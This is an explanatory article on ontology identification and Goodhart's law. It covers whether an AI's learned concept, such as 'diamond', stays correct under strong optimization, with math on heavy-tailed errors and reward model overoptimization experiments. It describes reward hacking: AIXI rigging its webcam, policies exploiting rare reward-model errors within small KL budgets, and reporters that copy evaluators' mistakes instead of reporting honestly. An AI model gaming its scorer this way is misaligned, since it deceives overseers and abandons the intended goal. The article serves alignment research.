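# Does a correctly identified concept stay correct under strong optimization?

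## What are a correctly identified concept and optimization against it?

Ontology identification is the problem of finding the part of an AI's internal model of the world that corresponds to a given human concept. The problem arises in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An AI that plans ahead has some internal model of the world, but that model may not divide the world into the same things a person would. Where a person sees rings, customers and diamonds in a jeweller's shop, an AI might represent atoms, or learned features that have no human name. To give such an AI a goal about diamonds, its designers have to find the part of its model that corresponds to "diamond".

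Suppose they find it, and the part they found agrees with human judgment on every stone anyone has checked. They can then have the AI look for plans that yield as much diamond as possible. A powerful planner compares many plans, including some very odd ones, and on a few of those the AI's concept of diamond may not match the human one. Researchers disagree about whether such a mismatch is only a sign of poor identification or a separate problem that remains after identification has succeeded.

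The diamond example comes from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopedia-style article about a program that turns as much of the universe as it can into diamond. Diamond avoids disputes about values because the amount of it has a crisp definition, the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Nobody has an equally short definition of a good outcome, so a difficulty that arises even for diamond will probably arise for the goals people care about more.

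### Concept, score and error

A *concept* is an internal representation that sorts or grades situations, such as "diamond" or "good outcome". The *world model* is the part of an AI that represents how the world is and predicts what will happen. In the diamond-making AI, a planner proposes a plan, such as growing crystals from methane in a heated chamber, and the world model predicts the result. A readout then turns that prediction into a number, the *score*. The *true value* is what the score should track, here the amount of diamond the plan would actually produce. The *error* is the score minus the true value, so a plan that would yield two kilograms but scores five has an error of plus three.

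Arbital describes the easiest possible readout. Suppose the world model stores each carbon atom as an object of type 6, with a list of the atoms it bonds with. The score is the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, is the opposite extreme. Its hypotheses about the world are arbitrary computer programs. One of those programs may contain an atom-by-atom model of the room, but no general rule leads from the program's code to the number of diamonds in the room. The programmers understand only the program's outputs, such as the predicted picture from a webcam. If they reward pictures of diamonds, AIXI will arrange for its webcam to record pictures of diamonds.

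*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case between these extremes. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the cameras will show, and a reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A good reporter translates the many variables into the one. Christiano and colleagues reserve "ontology identification" for the case where the predictor is a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, so the main challenge is finding the correspondence. The tutorial *Ontology identification* uses the term more broadly, for the problem of loading a goal into an agent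 whose representation of the world is likely to change later in ways its designers did not foresee.

Crude readouts of this kind already exist. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activations, and found that the probes usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was false. The cases where the probes failed would matter a great deal for a diamond scorer.

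Optimizing against a score means choosing options because they score high, with no hostility implied. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly the score drives the choice. The simplest measure of it is the number of options the optimizer compares. A more general one is *KL divergence*, which is how far a policy's choices have moved from those of a reference policy, such as the same system choosing without the score. It is calculated by dividing the optimizer's probability of choosing each option by the reference policy's, then averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the optimizer's choices. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* applies this measure to best-of-n sampling, in which a system draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If no two candidates tie, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 0.6 for the best of four, 5.9 for the best of a thousand and 12.8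 for the best of a million, so by this measure the best of a million applies only a little more than twice the pressure of the best of a thousand.

### Three standards of correctness

People usually call a concept "correctly identified" when it is *right on typical cases*, meaning that it nearly always matches human judgment on situations like those in the training and test data. Testers can establish this by drawing ordinary cases and checking them.

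Two concepts can agree on typical cases and still differ elsewhere. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. This is because an agent that reports what its world model contains can behave identically throughout training to one that gives whatever answer the human evaluators would judge to be true. The theorem concerns answers to questions, and it rules out only certainty, so a given training run may still produce an honest agent. But it extends naturally to the diamond case, where a scorer that counts diamonds and a scorer that counts "whatever the inspectors would call diamond" agree on every stone the inspectors judge correctly.

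A concept is *right on every case the optimizer can reach* if it gives the correct verdict on every plan the planner could find, given its options, time and search skill. This standard depends on the planner as well as the concept. For example, a rough concept of diamond may be right in every case if the planner can only choose among ten settings of a commercial crystal-growing machine, but the same concept may fail if the planner can design new materials. A scorer that meets the standard can also stop meeting it when the planner improves.

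The strictest standard requires a concept to be right on every conceivable case, including cases that no planner could bring about. An example is the question of how much diamond there is in a universe where carbon atoms are fundamental and contain no protons. The answer makes no practical difference to a planner in the actual universe. Designers may still aim for this standard, since they often cannot tell in advance what a stronger planner will be able to bring about.

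### Where a wrong score comes from

An error in the score can have four different origins, and a repair for one of them generally does nothing for the others.

The *readout* can be wrong even when the world model is correct. A probe meant to track diamond may instead track hardness or sparkle, which accompany diamond in all the training examples. If a plan would produce a hard, sparkling ceramic, the world model represents it correctly as a ceramic, but the probe still gives the plan a high score.

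The *world model* can be wrong, in which case even a perfect readout will give a false answer. In a mild case, the model predicts that a process will yield diamond, but it yields graphite. Arbital's thought experiment describes an extreme case, in which an agent that can entertain only universes of classical, indivisible atoms is placed in the real, quantum-mechanical world. The simplest explanation it can find for its observations is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its webcam. The agent then tries to maximize diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer. Its count of type-6 objects works as its programmers specified, but the objects it counts are not the carbon atoms of the real world.

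Designers check the concept against *human judgment*, which has faults of its own. Inspectors who see only photographs will pass a good fake. In an example from *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the gap between what people value and what they can observe, an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A genocide is under way in one of them, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks the two worlds about equally despite caring a great deal about the difference. Training can build such mistakes into the scorer. As Christiano and colleagues point out, if the human labels contain an error, the learning process will favour a reporter that copies the error over one that tells the truth.

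Finally, the *concept itself* may leave some cases undecided. Arbital gives the example of carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Someone who learned the word "diamond" before anyone knew of neutrons never decided whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts. Until someone decides, the true value for such a crystal is undefined, and so is the score's error. For diamond, the decision hardly matters. Arbital compares it to whether a chimpanzee is a person, where people might know all the facts about the animal's brain and abilities and still have to settle how much to care. A planner that maximizes the number of "persons" would need an answer, and people could not find it by looking inside the AI.

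### A million plans

A scorer can be correct on typical plans and still give poor results when a planner uses it to select one. Suppose there are a million plans for making diamond, ten of them excellent, and the scorer passes all ten along with one in every 10,000 of the poor plans, or about 100. It judges roughly 999,900 of the million plans correctly, so it is 99.99% accurate. But a planner that picks at random from the 110 or so plans that pass gets an excellent one only about one time in eleven.

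This happens because poor plans outnumber excellent ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny rate of mistakes among the poor plans can pass far more of them than the ten excellent ones. In general, if a fraction p of plans is excellent, and the scorer passes all of those and a fraction f of the rest, the chance that a passing plan is excellent is p / (p + (1 − p)f). To raise that chance from one in eleven to 99 in 100, the designers would have to cut the rate of wrong passes from one in 10,000 to about one in ten million. If excellent plans were a hundred times rarer and the scorer no better, the chance would fall to about one in a thousand.

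Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem, because testers who check the scorer on a thousand random plans have about a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes. The example also doesn't require extreme optimization. Keeping only the plans that pass means keeping a fraction of 0.00011. The KL divergence of this selection is minus the natural logarithm of that fraction, about 9.1, which is between the values for picking the best of a thousand plans and the best of a million.

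A second scorer with the same accuracy would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first scorer's. Of the 100 poor plans the first scorer passes, the second would pass 0.01 on average, so nearly every plan that passed both would be excellent. But two scorers that learned from the same photographs and inspectors are likely to share many mistakes, in which case the second would remove few of the poor plans.

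The example makes simplifications that could understate or overstate the problem. It picks at random among the plans that pass. A planner that instead takes the highest-scoring plan does better than one in eleven if the excellent plans score above the mistaken ones, and worse if they score below. Formal versions of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, address that question. The example also fixes the pool of plans in advance, whereas a search can move toward the scorer's mistakes, as people do when they construct adversarial inputs to fool image classifiers. Finally, the example assumes that the AI finds its plans by sifting a huge pool with a scorer, and some researchers reject that picture of how a capable agent would work.

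### Two answers

One answer is that identification is enough: an AI with the right concept, in the ordinary sense of right, will do well even if the concept is flawed in edge cases. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* argues for a version of this. It holds that an agent's values steer its thinking, including which plans it considers next, and are not what the agent optimizes. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking will also avoid inputs that would fool its values, because being fooled would get in the way of what it values. On this view, an AI that values diamonds has no more reason to look for convincing fakes than a collector has to commission forgeries for his own collection, and the million-plan sieve is a wrong description of how the AI would act.

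Christiano and colleagues have a different reason for optimism about unsettled cases. They see a good chance that correct answers to unambiguous questions would be enough for safety. They argue that if the world is going well, people are clearly alive and healthy. If it has become unclear whether they are, something has already gone wrong, so a planner can avoid borderline cases by insisting on a clear "yes".

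The other answer is that robustness, meaning correctness under strong optimization, is a separate requirement that a concept can fail even after it has been correctly identified. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on adversarial examples, accepts that machine learning is good at picking up complicated human concepts. But it argues that a function that judges natural inputs correctly nearly all the time is still not safe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones. The follow-up essay *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* goes further and argues that an approximate value function is almost never good enough to optimize. It holds that even a perfect model of human judgment would not fully solve the problem, because the options that look best to people are not the same as the options that are best.

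Much of the disagreement depends on whether a capable AI will search for whatever scores highest, and how hard it will search. Christiano and colleagues set that question aside in their own research. They list milder forms of optimization and "Goodharting" among the topics they are not working on, though they expect some of the listed problems to come up again on the way to a solution.

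## Why does choosing the highest score pick out mistakes?

The million-plan example sorted plans into passes and fails, but most scorers give each option a number equal to its true value plus some error. An option can rank first because its true value is high, its error is high, or both. The highest-scoring option therefore tends to have a large positive error, even when the errors average zero over all the options.

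### The optimizer's curse

This problem also occurs without AI, when decision analysts estimate the value of investments and other plans before a firm commits to one. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three projects that all have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each value with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a manager who picks that project and believes the estimate should expect a disappointment of 0.85. With 30 such projects, the expected disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

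The curse does not depend on the bell curve. The chosen option scores at least as high as the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so its error must be at least as large. The truly best option is the same whatever mistakes the scorer makes, so its error still averages zero. The chosen option's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if mistakes sometimes change the choice.

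Real differences between the options weaken the curse. In a simulation with three options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they lie three apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their article, which originally gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, describe the same bias in randomized experiments, where decision-makers deploy the treatment that performed best and its measured effect is partly due to luck.

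Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as noisy evidence and ranking options by their expected true value given that score. If true values vary around zero with variance *a*, and independent errors have variance *b*, both normal, the corrected estimate is the score times *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose true values have variance 1, a well-tested plan scores 4 with an error variance of 0.1, and an untested plan scores 5 with an error variance of 1. The corrected estimates are about 3.6 and 2.5, so the tested plan wins. But if every score is equally noisy, the correction shrinks them all by the same factor, which removes the disappointment without changing the choice. The correction also requires the designers to know how the errors are distributed, including at the extremes, and for a learned concept they usually don't.

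### Normal errors and heavy-tailed errors

Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error, and that the values and errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 10,000 normal draws is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 5.4. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up about 2.7 of the top score.

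The winner's score is twice its true value, but the winner is still a very good option. Only about one option in 300 has a true value that high, though a perfect scorer would have found one worth about 3.85. Harder selection keeps raising the winner's true value.

Now suppose only the errors change, and the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*² for every *x* above one. (These errors average two instead of zero, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking.) On average, one error in 10,000 exceeds 100, so the largest of 10,000 errors is typically about 100, while hardly any true value in the pool exceeds 4. The option with the largest error therefore nearly always has the highest score. Because the errors are independent of the true values, choosing that option is about as good as choosing at random.

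| Options compared | Top score, normal errors | Its true value | Largest error, 1/*x*² errors | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | about 10 | about 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | about 100 | about 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | about 1,000 | about 0.003 |

The difference comes from the most likely way to get a high score. When true values and errors are both normally distributed, a score of 10 is far more likely to combine a true value of 5 with an error of 5 than a true value of 0 with an error of 10. With 1/*x*² errors, one error in a hundred exceeds 10 on its own. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extremes thin out more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise. The 1/*x*² errors are heavy-tailed and the normal ones are light-tailed.

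Shrinking the errors only delays the problem. If every 1/*x*² error were ten times smaller, the largest of 100 errors would be near 1, and the best-scoring option would usually be truly good. But the largest of 10,000 would be near 10, and the best-scoring option's true value would be close to average again. As the number of options grows, the true value of the best-scoring one first rises and then falls back.

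El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find the same rise and fall even when the errors look negligible. True values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the standard deviation of the errors is only 1/256 that of the true values. With errors that follow a power law, the average true value of the selected options climbs as selection gets stronger, then drops sharply back to 0.5, the average without selection. With exponential errors, which are on the border between light and heavy tails, it climbs to about 0.99 and stays there.

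In the power-law case, the correlation between score and true value even turns negative among the top options. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to pass a given threshold, and when a power-law error exceeds some amount, the average excess is proportional to that amount. So the poor options that pass tend to exceed the threshold by more, and they get a disproportionate share of the very highest scores.

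### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These calculations assume a fixed pool of options and a fixed pattern of errors. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal, and only some of them fit those assumptions.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. It calls this variant the easiest to overcome, since Bayesian correction deals with it.

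*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the measure relates to the goal differently than it did where the measure was learned or tested. The learned rule may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship may change under extreme conditions. For example, a wind gauge that reads low in winds beyond its design limit gives wrong estimates of damage in the worst storms. A diamond scorer that learned from natural stones has the same problem when a planner proposes a material nobody has made. Errors can become heavy-tailed this way, because they can be small wherever testers sampled and enormous elsewhere.

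*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone acts on the measure, or on something correlated with the goal, without affecting the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the measure without teaching students anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example closer to AI. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better.

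In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever the user has already seen. The test for choosing the algorithm underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the test score and the true value had a correlation of 0.8, but the candidate with the highest test score had a true value of 986, while the best candidate had a true value of 56,539. The model is very simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer it as compelling evidence about real recommenders.

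*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be untrue, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a supplier could learn which stones a diamond scorer passes and make fakes to match. After causal or adversarial changes, the errors no longer follow the pattern that testers saw, so even an accurate estimate of the tail of the old error distribution would mislead.

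### When error depends on true value

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies outcomes by what happens to true value as the selection threshold rises. There is no Goodhart effect if true value climbs toward its maximum and the score stays informative among the selected options. In the *benign* regime, true value still climbs toward its maximum, but the correlation between score and value among the selected options fades to zero. The regime is *weak* if the average true value stays stuck below its maximum, and *strong* if it falls to its minimum. By these definitions, the normal example is benign and the 1/*x*² example is weak. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more loosely, for any case where the correlation among top options turns negative.

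In both examples, error was independent of true value, an assumption that is doubtful for a learned concept. A scorer trained on photographs of stones probably makes its largest mistakes on good fakes, which contain no diamond. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption in two cases.

In the light-tailed case, value and error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. If *a* is larger than *b*, the average true value of options scoring above a high threshold *m* provably grows like *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*), so dependence between value and error affects only how fast true value rises. If *a* is smaller than *b*, true value can fall instead. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the formula gives −*m*/4, so each extra point of score lowers true value by a quarter of a point on average. But that score would also be negatively correlated with true value on ordinary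 options, and testers would notice. Ordinary tests are a good guide to the extremes in this case because jointly normal variables have the same straight-line relationship everywhere.

Their heavy-tailed case offers no such reassurance. True values follow an exponential distribution with an average of one and a minimum of zero, and large errors are likely only when the true value is close to zero. The overall distribution of errors can still follow the 1/*x*² pattern. Among options that score above 100, the average true value is then about 0.0001, so this is the strong regime. Oddly, the average true value falls faster here when the error tail is thinner, because a large error then requires a true value even closer to zero. This one constructed example shows that the strong regime is possible, but not that it is common.

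Other constructions show that a scorer can do well in tests and still fail under strong selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a scorer whose error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value. Its errors have slightly heavier tails on worse options, and under strong enough selection the average true value falls without limit. Selection can also fail when errors have light tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the scorer makes normally distributed errors on options with true values between −1 and 1 and no errors on any others. At very high scores, nearly every selected option is a mediocre one with a large positive error, so the average true value never gets above about 1.

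A score's errors need not be random. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a world whose value is the sum of happiness and beauty, with resources that allow at most about 3.3 units of each at once. The score counts only happiness, so it underestimates the world's value by the amount of beauty. Maximizing the score produces 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, its value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, its value rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

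### A KL penalty does not protect against heavy tails

Developers usually limit optimization when they train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training on human preferences. The model learns to maximize its average score minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the model it started as. Developers hope this penalty keeps the model where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that staying close to the starting model doesn't ensure this when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, because for any target score and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

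With the 1/*x*² errors, one output in a trillion from the starting model has an error above a million. A policy could produce such outputs one time in 10,000 and otherwise behave like the starting model. Their errors average two million, so the average score would rise by about 200. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model would be only about 0.0017, compared with 0.6 for picking the best of four. With a threshold above a million, the same gain takes an even smaller KL divergence. If the scores had been normal with a standard deviation of one, a KL divergence of 0.0017 could have raised the average by at most 0.06. The other 9,999 outputs in 10,000 are distributed as before, so the average true value barely changes unless the rare outputs are disastrous.

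The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think score and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, so true value could grow too. They expect problems if developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, because a policy can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme and its ordinary outputs worse.

The paper finds a similar weakness in an optimizer that picks at random among options above a score threshold, so the problem is not limited to KL divergence. Suppose the errors are independent. If they are heavy-tailed, and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average true value of the selected options returns to the average for all options as the threshold rises. If their tail instead thins out faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, the average true value grows without limit,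 provided true value itself has no ceiling.

A designer could also cap the score. This removes the reward for ever more extreme outputs, but it is a problem where extremes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would lose its incentive to pursue huge gains and avoid huge losses. A cap that flattens scores smoothly without changing their order would not change which option best-of-n sampling chooses.

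### Error tails in real reward models

Whether these results threaten existing systems depends on how heavy the tails of their actual errors are, and few measurements exist. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the mid-sized Starling 7B-alpha. A model that reads a limited amount of text has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores cannot strictly have a heavy tail. They therefore tested whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range an optimizer might reach. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

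The Pythia scores on random strings and the Starling scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The best string from a direct search for high Starling scores scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Llama was so unlikely to write this string that making it do so 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02. This is far from the low-divergence exploit in the theorem.

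This result is only modestly reassuring. It covers two models from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers did not rule out that a stronger search would find better exploits. They measured scores, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed error but do not prove it.

In theory, optimization should never lower true value if errors are light-tailed and independent of it, but experiments with reward models have found that true value falls under hard optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true value, because outputs with high errors tend to have features that people dislike. They also acknowledge that the OpenAI reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails. A year later, Majka and El-Mhamdi still listed measuring the tails in real applications as future work.

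### What average accuracy implies about a maximized concept

Suppose testers know only that a scorer's errors average zero over ordinary options, with standard deviation σ. If a system draws n options from the same population and keeps the top scorer, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the winner's average error to σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1). For the best of four, this limit is 1.13σ, slightly above the 1.03σ limit for normally distributed errors. For the best of 10,000, the limits are 71σ and 3.85σ. Average accuracy is therefore nearly all the designers need to know when selection is weak, but it is of little help when selection is strong.

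Correlation has the same limits. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a score with a correlation of 0.9 to true value is safe for selecting the top 49% of options, but no fewer, and that safely selecting the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. This rule can be much too strict. In one of their examples, where value and error both follow power laws, selection does no harm until it reaches about one option in four million, and with normal errors it never does harm. Designers who know only the correlation cannot tell which case they are in.

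Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that the strong regime is plausibly the default and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The mathematics supports the second claim better than the first. Which regime applies depends on how value and error behave together at the extremes, and in several of the proven failures, value returns to its average instead of falling to its minimum.

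Testers can learn more by recording their largest errors as well as the average. Going from 100 tests to 10,000 raises the largest error from about 2.5σ to 3.9σ if errors are normally distributed, but raises it about tenfold if the chance of an error larger than *x* falls as 1/*x*². This check can reveal a heavy tail that begins within the range of the tests, but not errors on kinds of options that were never tested, such as a material nobody has made.

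## What happens when learned reward models are optimized hard?

Tests miss a reward model's mistakes on outputs nobody thought to test, but an experimenter can run the optimization first and then check the outputs it selects. This requires a true value for each selected output. For a chatbot's answers, the only direct source is human ratings, and it takes a great many of them to plot a reliable curve of true value against optimization strength. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by using a model in place of the human raters, and later experimenters have copied the design.

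### The gold model and its proxies

Their *gold reward model* has 6 billion parameters and was trained on real human preferences. The experiment defines its output as the true value. A language model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marks the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. A smaller reward model, the *proxy*, then trains on 90,000 of these comparisons. An optimizer selects answers that the proxy scores highly, and the gold model scores them too. The experimenters can compare the two scores at every level of optimization pressure and measure how the error grows.

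Gao and colleagues trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and optimized against them by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. *Overoptimization* is the regime in which more optimization raises the proxy's score but lowers the true value.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked highest as the number of candidates grew. The starting model's answers have an average gold score of zero.

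| Answers compared | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | a thing for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search selected the right answer from ten candidates but not from thirty. Results for single prompts are erratic, as the last two rows show, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

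### Two curves

Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the average gain in gold score. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting model. The gain is *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-n sampling and *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning, where the constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is the initial gain per unit of *d*, and β is how quickly that gain shrinks as *d* grows.

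The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope, α − 2β*d*, reaches zero at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). At twice that distance the gain is zero again, and beyond that the selected answers are worse than the starting model's. As an invented example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25, with gains measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The gain then peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or the best of about 150 answers. Selecting the best of six answers already gives a gain of about 0.75. The gain returns to zero at a KL divergence of 16, or the best of about 24 million answers.

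For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at a distance about 2.7 times greater. The formula cannot be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite, but Gao and colleagues found that the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000 and found that it still predicted the gold score well. They could not do the same for the proxy's own score, which rose roughly linearly with *d* but not closely enough for a straight line to predict it.

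The earlier calculations showed that independent, normally distributed errors could not produce these declines. Gao and colleagues attribute them mainly to extremal Goodhart, because selection moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* by Wang, Tian and colleagues, gives the same explanation for language models generally. Strong optimization favours outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. For such outputs, superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate the score.

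### What delays the peak

As proxies gain parameters, β falls smoothly, so the gold score peaks later and higher. More training data also helps above about 2,000 comparisons, but proxies trained on fewer were barely better than chance. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons helped a good deal, while four passes over the same 2,000 did not help.

Gao and colleagues suspected that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons might determine how well it withstands optimization, whether that accuracy comes from a larger model or more training data. They found weak evidence for this when they used reward models to pick the best of 1,000 responses. If it held generally, testers could predict a reward model's robustness from ordinary tests, but the experiments on direct preference optimization described below suggest it does not.

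Starting with a larger model made surprisingly little difference. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The larger policy gained less because it started with better answers, but it did not exploit the proxy more. This is weak evidence about far more capable optimizers, because the study compared only two sizes and neither model could reason about the scorer. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold once models can manipulate a proxy deliberately.

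Developers can also collect fresh preferences partway through training and fit a new reward model. Suppose they do this *k* times, so that each round covers a distance of *d*/*k*. If α and β stay the same and distances add up across rounds, the reinforcement-learning formula gives a total gain of *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*). Each doubling of the number of rounds then adds about 0.69β*d*. Gao and colleagues derived this without testing it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

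KL divergence was a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, because reinforcement learning used far more of it to reach the same gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when their gold scores were plotted against the proxy's score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A penalty on KL divergence didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It acted like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

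### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the best achievable gain grows like √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy.

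The rule comes from a simplified model. The possible answers have independent, normally distributed true values with standard deviation σ. A policy must choose an answer using only the comparisons, and it can move only a limited distance from a reference policy that ignores true value. Two limits follow.

- A policy within a KL divergence of *K* can gain at most σ√(2*K*) on average.
- *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and they carry no information about the rest. If a fraction *p* of answers is relevant to a given prompt, the policy is in effect looking for the best of about 2*pM* candidates. The average gain from that is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)).

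The lower limit applies. When data is the constraint, no amount of further optimization helps.

A policy can come within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling when the dataset is large. Aouad and colleagues take a set of about √(2*M*) answers, which is 774 answers for 300,000 comparisons, and compare every pair once to rank the whole set. The policy then picks the best relevant answer in the set. The gap is about √2 because log √(2*M*) is half of log 2*M*. Noisy labels don't change the form of the rule, though it may take more data before the rule applies.

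In this model the gain levels off and never falls. The ideal proxy gives every answer outside the data the average score, so optimization doesn't favor those answers. Assigning the average score is the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse. A trained network has to extrapolate to unfamiliar answers, and some of the scores it gives them will be too high. The rule is therefore best read as a ceiling on the peak, and it doesn't account for the decline afterward.

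Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Their largest dataset had 1,000 prompts, covering code, mathematics and other topics, with 300 pairs of answers for each. They trained ten versions of each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each version, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n up to 8,192.

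For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form *a* + *b*√log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks (R² = 0.992), while curves based on √*M* and *M* explained 80.3% and 57.1%. The √log *M* curve had an R² of 0.989 for the middle proxy and 0.972 for the largest, and the fit stayed above 0.94 when random noise changed about a third of the labels. It also held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with a smoother method that reweights the same samples in favour of high scores.

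The evidence for the square root is weaker than it appears from these figures. A curve based on log *M* reached 0.990 for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the square root. Statistical tests clearly favoured the square root only for the two larger proxies with clean labels. Over the range tested, the two curves are almost linear functions of each other. They would separate at larger *M*, since another 500-fold increase would add as much gain as the last one under log *M* but only about three-quarters as much under √log *M*.

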